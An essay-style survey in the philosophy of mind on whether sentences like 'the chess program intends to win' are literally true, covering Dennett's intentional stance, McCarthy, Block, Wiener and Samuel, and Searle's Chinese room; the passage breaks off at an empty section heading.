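# Attributing intention to computers: is "the chess program intends to win" literally true?

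## What the sentence "the program intends to win" can mean

People describe computers with words they first learned to use for one another. They say that a chess program "wants" the centre, "threatens" a queen, "tries" to hold a bad position and "intends" to win. This agentive vocabulary presents its subject as a doer with aims. Philosophers of mind, action and language disagree about what such sentences mean when the subject is a machine. Some think they are literally true, some think they are truths about the people who built or use the machine, and some think they are figures of speech.

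A club player who is a knight down after twenty moves against the program on a laptop might say, "It intends to win." Stronger players talk in much the same way. Annotating a game between two programs in *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote that the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, which had just pushed a pawn, "is trying to extract the maximum from its position". Will Bridewell observes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* that researchers still describe AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol, as wanting to win and as placing its stones intentionally.

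The other example comes from a designer of Watson, a question-answering computer that IBM built to play the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In 2011 it beat two champions of the show, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. For each clue, Watson ranked possible answers, computed a confidence in each and, according to Discover's *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy*, pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the top answer was high enough. David Ferrucci, who led the work, told New York Times reporter John Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, why Watson was slower to buzz when its confidence was low: "It sort of wants to get beaten when it doesn't have high confidence." He added, "It doesn't want to look stupid."

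Ignorance of how Watson worked cannot explain these remarks. Ferrucci hedged the first with "sort of" but left the hedge out of the second. In the same interview, he also changed the grammatical subject from "Watson" to "we". Watson had answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities", and Ferrucci said of the category title that "we had very little confidence that that's the distinguishing feature". The "we" could mean the IBM team, which had decided how Watson should treat category titles, or Watson, which computed the confidence, and Ferrucci did not need to specify which.

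### Intention, intentionality and desire

Intention is the state of intending to do something, or the aim with which someone does it. Philosophers use "intentionality" for something much wider, the power of a mental state to be about things or to represent them. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and to a picture of the mind as a bow that can be aimed at different targets. A belief that the bishop is lost has intentionality, and so do the hope that the opponent will overlook it and the fear that she won't. Intentions have it too, but they are only one kind of mental state that does, with a special role in bringing about action.

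Someone may therefore grant that a number in a chess program's memory is about a position on the board, and still deny that the program intends anything. The word "intentional" is confusing because it is the adjective for both "intention" and "intentionality". Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a way of predicting a system by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires, takes its name from intentionality, or aboutness, whereas an intentional foul in football is one committed on purpose. Bridewell needs both senses and distinguishes them in a footnote.

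Ferrucci spoke of wanting, which also differs from intending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers of action broadly agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense in which trying to get a thing is a sign of wanting it. Someone who acts from duty may say that she doesn't want to, but she lacks only the appetite for it. A person can also want to do something without intending to do it. A chess player may want to take a pawn and want just as much to keep her king safe, but she intends to take the pawn only when she has settled on taking it. Michael Bratman, who developed an influential account of intentions as plans, holds that even a person's strongest desire can fall short of an intention, since it need not commit her to acting.

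Donald Davidson added that an agent cannot intend what it believes to be impossible, though it can want it. A beginner playing the world champion may badly want to win but, if she thinks she can't, intend only to survive thirty moves. So "Watson wants" could be true where "Watson intends" is false, and showing that a machine has a goal is not enough to show that it has an intention.

### Acting intentionally, acting with an aim, intending for later

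In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe begins with three ways we speak of intention. A single chess move can illustrate all three. A player captures a pawn with her knight. She does this intentionally, meaning that her hand did not slip onto the wrong piece. She does it with the aim of opening a line towards the enemy king. She also intends to bring a rook to that line later, though she has not yet moved the rook.

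One of these can occur without another. People do some things intentionally but for no particular reason, such as doodling. They also intend to do things they have taken no step towards. The encyclopedia's example is a person who means to write a book review but has yet to open the book. A harder case is Anscombe's man who pumps water into the supply of a house. He knows the water is poisoned but does not care either way, because he is only doing the job the owner pays him for. On the encyclopedia's account, he poisons the household intentionally without intending to poison anyone. Anscombe's own account suggests that he does not poison them intentionally. She defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and she held that "I was only doing my job" is not the right sort of answer when the question is about the poisoning. Since philosophers disagree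 about what this man intends or does intentionally, such questions are unlikely to be easy to settle for a machine.

One action has many descriptions, and the agent may know that she is doing it under one description but not under another. Anscombe's question does not apply to an action under a given description if the agent can answer, "I did not know I was doing that." For example, a chess player may intentionally take a pawn with her knight without noticing that the move also shuts in her own bishop. In that case, she did not shut in the bishop intentionally.

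Anscombe thought it implausible that "intend" has three separate meanings, and philosophers have since done much work to explain what unites its three uses. Even so, the claim about a machine differs from one use to another. Sadler's comment on Leela was about the aim of a move already played. "It intends to win", said at move twenty, is about something that may be forty moves off, and it comes closest to what Bridewell, following Bratman, calls future-directed intention, a commitment to a later action. Criminal law similarly distinguishes a killing that someone planned in advance from one that the killer intended only in the moment.

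### Literal use and what it differs from

A speaker uses a word literally when she uses it in a sense it really has, so that her sentence is true or false as it stands. A literal sentence can still be false, as "Toronto is a U.S. city" is. The word "literal" itself confuses some disputes about machines. Evans and Green (2006) report in *Metaphor and Metonymy* that Raymond Gibbs found several definitions of it in cognitive science. In one, the opposite of literal is anything poetic, exaggerated or indirect, and in another it is only metaphor.

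To take a word metaphorically is to reinterpret it in a way that departs from its ordinary reading but still depends on it, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* describes figurative language in general. A hearer who did not know what the sun is could not understand Romeo's "Juliet is the sun". The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan made an easily paraphrased figurative remark about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997: "The machine has no fear." A columnist in Time's *Kasparov* explained that the machine calculates so far ahead that, once it has established that its own position is safe, it can take attacking chances that no human would take. Seirawan's sentence is literally true of Deep Blue, as it is of a chair, but he was using it to say something about how Deep Blue plays.

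Reimer and Camp, in *Metaphor*, list irony, metonymy and hyperbole among the figures of speech other than metaphor. In metonymy, a speaker names one thing to talk about something connected with it. "The Kremlin refused" is about officials, not a building, and "the program intends to win" might similarly be about programmers.

A metaphor can also wear out. In Stern (2007), in *The Life and Death of a Metaphor, or the Metaphysics of Metaphor*|

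A dying metaphor ends in a "literal afterlife", in which its once metaphorical content becomes one of the word's ordinary meanings. "Blockbuster" named a bomb that could flatten a city block before it meant a successful film, and few filmgoers think of bombs. Bowdle and Gentner (1999), in *Metaphor Comprehension*, contrast such words with a fresh metaphor like "Science is a glacier", where "glacier" has no settled general meaning and the hearer has to work one out. If "wants", said of software, has become a dead idiom, then "the program wants the centre" is literally true in a second meaning of "wants", and we can't infer from it whether the program has what a person has. Stern warns against guessing at such histories without evidence. The phrase "a fork in the road", for example, began with a literal use of "fork" for anything that branches, though it looks like a dead metaphor.

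When a meaning is extended, by contrast, the word keeps its one meaning, and people find that it is true of more things than they had supposed. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Pieces of Mind* gives the example of echolocation. Scientists discovered it in bats and at first thought humans lacked it, but they now have some reason to ascribe it to humans too. In the book, the philosopher Carrie Figdor makes the corresponding claim about psychological verbs. When biologists write that fruit flies decide or that neurons prefer, Figdor, in *1. The Problem*, takes them to be referring to the same activities as when they write about people.

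A speaker who says the sentence in pretence uses the words with their usual meanings but does not assert it as fact. In *Tigran Petrosian's engine-like wisdom*, Sadler describes another engine game and has the program Stockfish say "I can hold this!" Readers don't look for a new sense of "say". Whole conversations can involve such pretence. The literary scholar Harold Skulsky pointed out that talk often rests on shared assumptions that nobody present has to believe, some of which people "routinely pretend to believe" in a given setting. Chess commentary may be such a setting.

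One way to tell these uses apart is to ask the speaker whether the program really intends to win. Someone who meant a metaphor will offer a paraphrase. The question will puzzle someone using a dead idiom. Someone who believes in the extended meaning will say yes, the program intends to win just as you do. Someone who is pretending will say "of course not" and carry on. Real speakers are often less clear about what they mean, and may never have asked themselves.

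### How a classical chess program picks a move

A classical chess program has two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search works through possible sequences of moves and replies. The evaluation function scores the position at the end of each sequence by how good it is for one side, usually in pawns and hundredths of a pawn. Most of the score comes from counting pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a knight about 3. Features such as a well-placed rook add small amounts.

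Here is a tree with invented numbers. White is to move, and plus figures favour White.

```
White to move
|
|-- Knight takes pawn ............ lowest: -2.00
|     |-- Black retakes knight ... -2.00
|     |-- Black castles .......... +1.00
|
|-- Rook to the open file ........ lowest: +0.10
      |-- Black castles .......... +0.30
      |-- Black opposes the rook . +0.10
```

The program starts from the numbers at the ends and works back. Black moves second and will prefer low numbers, so each White move is worth only the lower of the two figures beneath it: −2.00 for the capture (a pawn gained, a knight lost) and +0.10 for the rook move. White prefers high numbers, so the program compares −2.00 with +0.10 and plays the rook move. In one line:

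max( min(−2.00, +1.00), min(+0.30, +0.10) ) = +0.10

The highest score in the tree, +1.00, comes after the capture, but the program doesn't choose that move because Black can prevent that outcome. Someone watching might say that the program wanted the pawn but saw that Black was guarding it.

A real program does this on a much larger scale and stops when its time runs out. It scores checkmate higher than any count of pieces, so lines that lead to checkmate rank highest. Kasparov described the procedure in a 1996 Time essay, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, when Deep Blue could examine more than 100 million positions a second. He wrote that computers are "notoriously materialistic" because they mostly count pieces, and that they do not understand the game. Yet he also wrote that when Deep Blue unexpectedly sacrificed a pawn, he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across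 the table.

### The answers people give

Some people hold that "the program intends to win" is literally true. The program compares possible futures and picks moves according to whether they lead towards winning, and they count this as intending, or as enough of it for the sentence to be true. Dennett's followers would add that the program's opponents predict its moves by treating it as a player who means to win.

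Others attribute the intention to people. Programmers chose the rule and the numbers, and a user started the game. On this view, the program has a purpose only because people gave it one, just as people give a printed threat its meaning.

People who read the sentence as a figure of speech may take it as a metaphor, a pretence, or a humanised idiom, which borrows words for human minds without claiming that the thing described has a mind. Bridewell says that such language about AlphaGo tends to be loose and metaphorical, and complains that it hides how little has been explained. According to the review of Figdor's book, Bennett and Hacker take the stricter position that psychological words make no sense outside the human case.

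Another answer is that the sentence is true in a wider sense than people first had in mind. Figdor's examples are living things and their parts, so applying this view to chess programs takes an extra step. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor considers the strongest rival to be a closely related view, that the words are literal in both cases but refer to one thing in humans and another elsewhere.

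Two people can agree about every number in the search tree and still disagree about whether the program intends to win. They may disagree about what intending requires, such as a commitment that outlasts the present move or knowledge of what one is doing. They may also disagree about whether the machine's internal workings matter. Bridewell notes that AlphaGo had no internal counterparts of beliefs or desires, and that this made no difference to Lee Sedol, who could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent would do. Finally, they may disagree about whether an aim that someone else installed can be the machine's own, or about what speakers mean, which is a separate question from what is true of the machine, as Seirawan's remark about fear shows.

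People can also give different answers for different sentences. Someone could consistently hold that Leela pushed its pawn intentionally, that the aim of winning belonged to its programmers, and that Ferrucci was joking.

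## The case that it is literally true because it predicts and explains

Anyone who plays against a chess program has to guess what it will do next, and the easiest way to guess is to assume that it is trying to win. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that if we can predict and explain what a machine does by crediting it with beliefs and aims, then it has them, or we at least have good reason to think so. The best-known version of this argument began with a chess computer.

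### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its replies. He called the strategies she could use "stances".

She could take the physical stance, finding out the state of every component and using physics to trace the effects of her keystroke through the machine until it printed a move. She would not need to assume anything about what the machine is for. Dennett thought this would work in principle but nobody could do it, because there are far too many variables. People take the physical stance towards computers mainly when something has gone wrong, such as a flood damaging the machine.

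From the design stance, she would read the program and follow its instructions herself. She does not need to know anything about the chips, but she has to assume that each part does its job, so her prediction fails if the machine breaks down. With the small search tree shown earlier, she would work through the figures by hand and predict the rook move. Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

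From the intentional stance, she asks what the best move would be, given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the machine has. She now assumes both that the machine works and that it was designed well enough to find the most rational move. In the example, she sees that Black would retake the knight and concludes, without looking at a score, that a machine that wants to keep its pieces will not take the pawn.

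This prediction can go wrong in more ways than the others. A breakdown or a design flaw will spoil it. If the programmers gave pawns too high a value, the machine may take the pawn after all, and she could not have foreseen this by reasoning about rational chess. She may not know what information the machine has, such as whether it knows of her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. The position may have no single best move, or she may be worse than the machine at finding it. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" and credited programmers with making them come true often enough to be useful.

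Dennett defended the intentional stance on the grounds that it works when no other kind of prediction is manageable. But a chess player today can often predict her opponent's moves another way, by installing a copy of the program. Given the same settings and the same fixed amount of search, the copy will usually choose the same move. This is prediction from the design stance, with a laptop doing the computation. How much someone needs the intentional stance therefore depends on what other methods of prediction they have, and Dennett later had to explain what it offers to someone who could do without it.

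### From useful talk to real patterns

In his 1971 paper, Dennett does not argue that the chess computer literally wants to win. He had defined an intentional system only as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, so he called it misplaced to doubt whether the computer "really" has them. We could speak of its "information-store" and "goal-specifications" instead and make the same predictions. He described the computer's rationality as "pinched and artificial".

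Dennett also thought that we take a computer's good sense for granted when we say it kept its knight at home because it wanted to avoid losing the piece. He compared this to taking out a loan of intelligence, which a theorist must repay by describing a mechanism that doesn't need good sense. The programmers of a classical chess program can describe that mechanism in full, since they wrote the search and the evaluation function.

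An online textbook chapter, *The Intentional Stance*, concludes that Dennett is an eliminativist, meaning he thinks beliefs and desires belong to an outdated folk theory and do not really exist in machines or people. That reading is compatible with his 1971 paper but not with his later ones.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) wrote that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". One of his examples is a chess computer that will not take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook, and does not want to. He said that we can choose whether to use the strategy, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

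To keep this definition from including everything, Dennett excluded things like lecterns, because attributing beliefs and desires to them gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. A lectern behaves exactly as it would if it believed that it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

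Dennett then took up an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They would not need to treat us as believers, so perhaps we are believers only to observers with limited minds. Dennett replied that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not understand what was going on in the market unless they saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

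The same reply applies to the player who has a copy of her opponent's program. The copy lets her predict the rook move, but it does not show her that a different program, written by other programmers for other hardware, would also have left the pawn alone, or that both would have taken it if Black could not recapture. She can see this immediately if she thinks of both programs as trying to keep their pieces.

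To decide whether such a pattern is real, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, borrowed a test from the mathematics of randomness. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of it. He illustrated this with frames of 900 black or white dots, all showing the same five black bars but with different amounts of random speckle. Sending any frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the speckle is light, sending "ten black, then ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes fewer.

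We can try the test on chess. Dennett estimated in *True Believers* that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have anything to be said for them, and in *Real Patterns* that the stance usually rules out ninety per cent. Suppose that a player has 32 legal moves and that the assumption that she is trying to win reduces the serious candidates to 4. The number of bits needed to record her choice falls from 5 to 2:

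log₂(32) − log₂(4) = 5 − 2 = 3 bits saved per move

Over forty moves, the record shrinks from roughly 200 bits to 80, though a move outside the four candidates would take extra bits. Anyone reading the record must also know enough chess to work out the same four candidates, but that knowledge has to be supplied only once for any number of games. If a program picked its moves at random, the assumption would not shorten the record.

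Dennett's own example is a chess program built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Mathematicians have proved that a suitable arrangement of cells can carry out any computation, including a chess program. You could predict what such a configuration will do by following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out White's best move. Someone who takes the second approach, Dennett wrote, treats the configuration as a chess player performing intentional actions and "trying to achieve checkmate", which is very close to saying that it intends to win.

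Dennett called his position a mild realism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a stronger realist, would count beliefs as real only if the brain contained matching structures. Dennett did not require this, and he accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each making different errors, with no deeper fact to decide between them. For example, one observer might say that an old chess program wants to win and another that it wants to collect pieces. They will expect the same move most of the time. When the program takes a poisoned pawn, the first must call it a mistake, and when it gives up its queen to force checkmate, the second is surprised. If both predict about equally well, both patterns are real on Dennett's view. Someone could inspect the program's code and find that it scores checkmate above any number of pieces, but she would then have switched to the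 design stance.

### McCarthy's conditions for particular words

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, agreed with much of this but wanted criteria for ascribing particular mental qualities to particular machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that ascribing a belief, a want or an intention to a machine is legitimate when it "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". Whether the ascription is also useful depends on whether it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

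If you hear that a club player who is a knight up intends to win, you can predict that she will probably refuse a draw, avoid repeating the position and head for checkmate when she sees one. You can predict the same things when you hear that a program intends to win, if it scores a draw as zero and its own position as +3. You might also expect the woman to be disappointed if she loses, but you would be wrong to expect that of the program. McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and declined even to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". On that policy, the program's lack of disappointment does not make it illegitimate to say that it intends to win.

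He thought, though, that Dennett had credited chess programs with more of a mind than they had. They had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and he believed this lack explained many of their weaknesses. No program of the time could represent the idea that Black had a backward pawn (one that has fallen behind its neighbours) and that White might cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it.

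McCarthy doubted that a single definition could pick out the belief-states of every machine, so he offered criteria for judging a whole scheme of ascription. In a good scheme, the beliefs are mostly consistent, include some of their obvious consequences and change sensibly with new information. The machine also does what it believes will achieve its goals. The scheme should be economical too, which is why we ascribe no beliefs to a stone. A scheme for the program in the search tree might count the figure −2.00 as the belief that the capture loses two pawns' worth of material. This scheme meets the criteria fairly well, since the figure changes with the position and the program acts on it.

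McCarthy also wanted to distinguish a machine's deliberate actions from things that merely happen in it. He proposed that an output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Other things might also have been different in that case, so he said we judge such claims within a simplified theory that divides the situation into separate parts, letting us change one and hold the rest fixed. When two ski instructors disagree about whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees or because he put his weight on the wrong ski, they can settle it because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate factors.

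The program in the search tree chose the rook move, which scored +0.10. Suppose now that it had aimed to lose. If we change only White's preference, so that White also goes for the lowest number, the outer "max" in the earlier calculation becomes "min":

min( min(−2.00, +1.00), min(+0.30, +0.10) ) = −2.00

The program takes the pawn and loses its knight. Its move is different, so the original rook move was deliberate. But a programmer might make the change by reversing the sign of every score in the evaluation function. The program uses those scores both to choose White's move and to forecast Black's reply:

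max( min(+2.00, −1.00), min(−0.30, −0.10) ) = −0.30

The figure −0.30 belongs to the rook move, so the program plays the same move as before. It now predicts that Black will also try to lose and will refuse to take the knight. Whether the rook move was deliberate therefore depends on which part of the program we count as its intention. McCarthy warned that a useful concept like deliberate action may seem to vanish when we look at it too closely. In ordinary talk about players, we would change White's aim and leave Black's alone, and by that standard the move was deliberate.

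In a glossary of mental terms, McCarthy proposed that a machine intends an action if it believes it will perform the action and also believes it could do otherwise. He offered this as one axiom among several for a predicate, intends(actor, action, state), rather than as a definition, so something might intend an action without meeting the condition. He mentioned that the philosopher David Armstrong also required a commitment to perform the action one way or another, and he was willing to let several versions of intention coexist.

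At the end of its search, the program has a chosen move and scores for the moves it rejected. If we count these as beliefs that it will move the rook and that it could move the knight, then by the axiom it intends to move the rook. It is harder to show that the program intends to win, because something has to count as a belief that it will win. When a classical program is a knight up at move twenty, its score of about +3 mostly reflects the count of pieces and does not forecast the result. If the search later finds a forced checkmate, the program has an answer to everything Black can do, as well as other moves that would let Black escape. The axiom then applies quite naturally. But a person can intend to win while doubting that she will, which is a good reason not to turn the axiom into a definition.

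The axiom also seems to count foreseen side effects as intended. Anscombe's man at the pump believes that he will poison the household and that he could stop pumping. The axiom implies that he intends to poison them, though on the usual account he does not. Likewise, a chess program whose best move happens to block in its own bishop would intend to do so. Later formal definitions of intention add conditions to exclude such side effects.

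### Usefulness as evidence

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the success of Dennett's intentional stance as evidence that a system really is an agent, and as especially good evidence when we cannot explain the system properly without it. Physicists have the same sort of evidence for gravity, since assuming that it exists explains so much. Dennett himself came to say that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the stance is an intentional system by definition, but List expects many readers to feel that this makes agency depend on the observer. He compares the stance's success to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself.

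His main subject is free will, which he says requires a system to be an intentional agent, to have alternatives to choose from, and to have mental states that control what it does. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or rankings of possible states. He mentions chess computers only as an example of narrow AI, but they easily fit these definitions. A chess program's record of the board represents how things are, and its evaluation function ranks positions.

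His account of control is close to McCarthy's account of deliberate action. A mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted that way without that state, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. The program meets the second condition, which McCarthy's account lacks, if it would also have moved the rook on a faster laptop or with different software running in the background. Its ranking of positions would then explain the move better than the details of the hardware.

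List rejects the objection that, because the program is only an algorithm underneath, speaking of it as an agent is just a convenience. He argues that a correct low-level description does not make a high-level one incorrect. A person's brain is a mass of electrochemical signals, and she still votes for a party because she prefers its policies.

By Dennett's definition, a machine has intentions if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well over a long period. List treats that success as evidence of intentions, so someone could still look inside the machine and conclude that it has none.

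### Thermostats

The most familiar objection to this approach is that it implies that thermostats have beliefs, as McCarthy and Dennett both admit. McCarthy described a thermostat that turns the heat off a degree above the setting and on a degree below it. He credited it with only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. He said that he was partly trying to provoke, and John Searle took the example as a sign that the approach had gone badly wrong. If a chess program intends to win only in the way that a thermostat believes the room is cold, then the club player who says it intends to win is claiming much less than she seems to be.

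McCarthy answered in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that counting a thermostat as intentional is like including 1 in the number system. Nobody needs arithmetic to deal with a single object, but it would be odd to start the numbers at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful. He thought Dennett came close to doing this by requiring a fuller set of beliefs and goals than necessary.

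He also described a time when the upstairs of his own house was too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. A plumber could describe all this without "believe" or "try", but the words helped to sort out the possible faults.

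Dennett replied that the differences are of degree but very large, with no single point at which a machine becomes a believer. With a different sensor, a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. If the thermostat also had a way to see people shivering, some geographical information, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would be harder to use for anything but heating rooms, and it would be more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about the room it heats.

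By this measure, chess programs are an unusual case. A program's inner workings are far more elaborate than a thermostat's, and very little apart from chess has a structure that fits them. But the program's only contact with the world is receiving and sending moves. It would run exactly as before if those moves controlled crates in a warehouse that had to obey the rules of chess. A dog has a much richer connection with its dinner, so Dennett can say that the program wants to win while conceding that it wants this in a thinner sense than the dog wants to eat.

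### Lookup tables

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one is intelligent, because they process information differently. He allows that intelligent things may work differently from people, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms.

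His thought experiment is a machine that talks by looking up its replies. Its makers store every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's side sounds sensible. Whatever you type, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches yours so far and prints the next line. McCarthy had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956. Nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many conversations to store.

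Chess has real lookup tables, however. An endgame tablebase records the result with best play for positions with few pieces left, and the largest complete ones cover up to seven pieces, including the kings. Programmers build them by working backwards from checkmate. Once a program with a tablebase reaches such an ending, it can stop searching, look up each position it could move to, and pick the one with the best stored result. If the position is a theoretical win, the program will win however well its opponent plays. The assumption that it is trying to win and is good at it works better here than ever, so by Dennett's definition the program is an intentional system.

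Dennett has some reason to accept this. The seven-piece tables fill many terabytes, but anyone with enough computing time could regenerate them from the rules of chess and the instruction to find the best result for each side. A vast amount of data therefore has a short description, which is what he means by a real pattern. He also denied that a real pattern has to come from a matching process inside the thing that shows it. A defender might add that the programmers' method of building the table included a search for winning moves, but this explains the moves by the table's history, and the question is about the program playing now.

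Block's objection is less of a problem for List, who can say that the stance gave us good evidence of agency and that looking inside gave us better evidence against it. McCarthy also cared about what is inside, and his test for deliberate action puts him on Block's side because it can distinguish between two machines that behave identically. A program that looks up results still has a rule for picking the best one. If a programmer reverses that rule, the program will give up winning positions, so there is something in it that could count as an aim. A table that stores one move for each position and nothing else could play exactly the same games, but nobody could make it play to lose without replacing its contents.

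Modern engines often search through the middlegame and consult a tablebase when few pieces remain. If the search makes it true that the engine intends to win, the claim may stop being true just when the win becomes certain.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

A club player cannot predict a modern engine's move by working out the best move herself, because she would have to play as well as the engine does. She can instead use another strong engine, written by different programmers, to find the best move. When that prediction is right, she has made it without knowing anything about her opponent's code, only that it is trying to win and is good at it. Without such help, she seems unable to use the intentional stance to predict the machines that people most readily say intend to win.

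Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, discusses a similar case in *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose that Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, and would guess the same next move for either of them in any given position. But because he believes that Kasparov is the better player, he expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that are wins for Kasparov. The game could also end in a vast number of draws or losses, any of which would count against his belief. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city may have no idea where the friend driving her to the airport will turn next, yet be quite sure that they will get there.

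People can predict that a chess engine will win without being able to predict its moves, which suits the sentence "it intends to win" because that sentence is about the result. But people can also predict where a pinball will end up without being able to predict its path, and nobody thinks the ball intends to reach the hole. An engine differs from the ball in that it will look for another way to win when its plan fails, whereas a ball that meets a barrier stays there. However, a thermostat also keeps a room at the same temperature through unpredictable weather, so reaching a predictable result by unpredictable steps does not distinguish engines from thermostats.

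Yudkowsky did not offer his example as evidence of intention, and using it that way raises a further difficulty, because Mr. G also intends to win. We expect Kasparov to win because he is stronger, and we would expect a weak chess program to lose even though it has the same aim. To find out what the aim contributes, we have to keep the strength fixed and change the aim, for example by setting the same engine to lose. If it then loses to opponents it could easily beat, its aim affects the result.

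## The case that the intention belongs to the programmers and users

People decide whether a chess engine plays to win or to lose, and it plays to win only because its programmers set it to do so. Someone can therefore accept that the aim affects the engine's moves and still say that the aim belongs to people. One early defender of this view had written a game-playing program that learned to beat him.

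### Wiener and Samuel on a checkers program

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. His main example was checkers. The simplest game-playing machine, he explained, evaluates positions using fixed weights for pieces, mobility and so on. A learning machine also pauses from time to time to review past games and work out which weights fit best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers machine could beat its programmer.

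Wiener thought that designers had partly lost control of such machines. They no longer understood many of the steps by which a machine reached its conclusions, or "what the real tactical intentions of many of its operations may be". He did not say whose intentions these were. But a designer who does not know what a move is for can hardly have had its purpose in mind.

Arthur Samuel, who had written a learning checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what has been put in. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down. Elsewhere in the reply he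 allowed that programs might one day change those rules too, or design better machines, but only after someone had instructed them how to proceed.

Samuel wanted his program to win at checkers, but he did not intend it to sacrifice a particular piece on the fourteenth move of a particular game, because he had no idea the position would arise. He would have counted the sacrifice as a subsidiary intention, since the program worked it out from the aim of winning by a method he had written. But people do not automatically intend whatever follows from things they intend, any more than a student who accepts Euclid's axioms believes every theorem. If the subsidiary intention is really an intention, it has to be somebody's, and it was not Samuel's. Perhaps he didn't think it was really an intention, since he put "intentions" in quotation marks. His claim is easier to defend if it means that he intended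 the program to win and that nobody intended the sacrifice.

A programmer may also specify something other than what she wants. Wiener imagined a factory owner who wants to make money and has his bottle factory programmed for maximum output. He goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Anyone who says that the factory's aim is really the owner's has to choose whether that aim is maximum output or profit. Such a mismatch is less likely in chess, because programmers who score checkmate highest do want their program to give checkmate.

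Much of the quarrel between Wiener and Samuel was about danger. Wiener thought that a machine could do great harm without wanting to, by working faster than people could understand it. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still considered these fears largely unjustified, and quoted Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of machines were not those of "an independent will and purpose". So the two men may have disagreed less about whether machines have wills than about whether that matters to how dangerous they are.

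### The Chinese room and the chess room

Samuel's argument was about where a machine's aims come from. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued from what a program is, and his argument would apply even to a program that nobody had written.

Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside hand in questions in Chinese, and the man uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Since he is doing just what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program.

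Ten years later, Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out in numbered steps. In slightly simpler words:

1. Programs are formal. They deal with symbols by shape, without reference to meaning.
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by shape does not amount to having contents, and is not enough to produce them.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to give anything a mind.

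Searle accepted that some machines can think, because he regarded people as biological machines, and he left open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon. But he held that brains produce minds through their particular chemistry and structure, so any other machine would need equivalent causal powers. A computer simulation of a stomach will not digest a pizza, and he saw no reason to expect a simulated brain to produce a mind.

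In a 1999 article for The New York Review of Books, Searle replaced the Chinese in his Chinese room argument with chess. The man in the room knows nothing about chess, and the symbols he receives and hands out stand for positions and moves. With a good enough rule book he will win games, and people outside will say he plays well. This version bears more directly on intention than the original. The man hands out symbols intentionally, but he does not win intentionally, because he doesn't know he is playing a game. If anyone intends to win, it is the people who wrote the book.

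### Which step the critics reject

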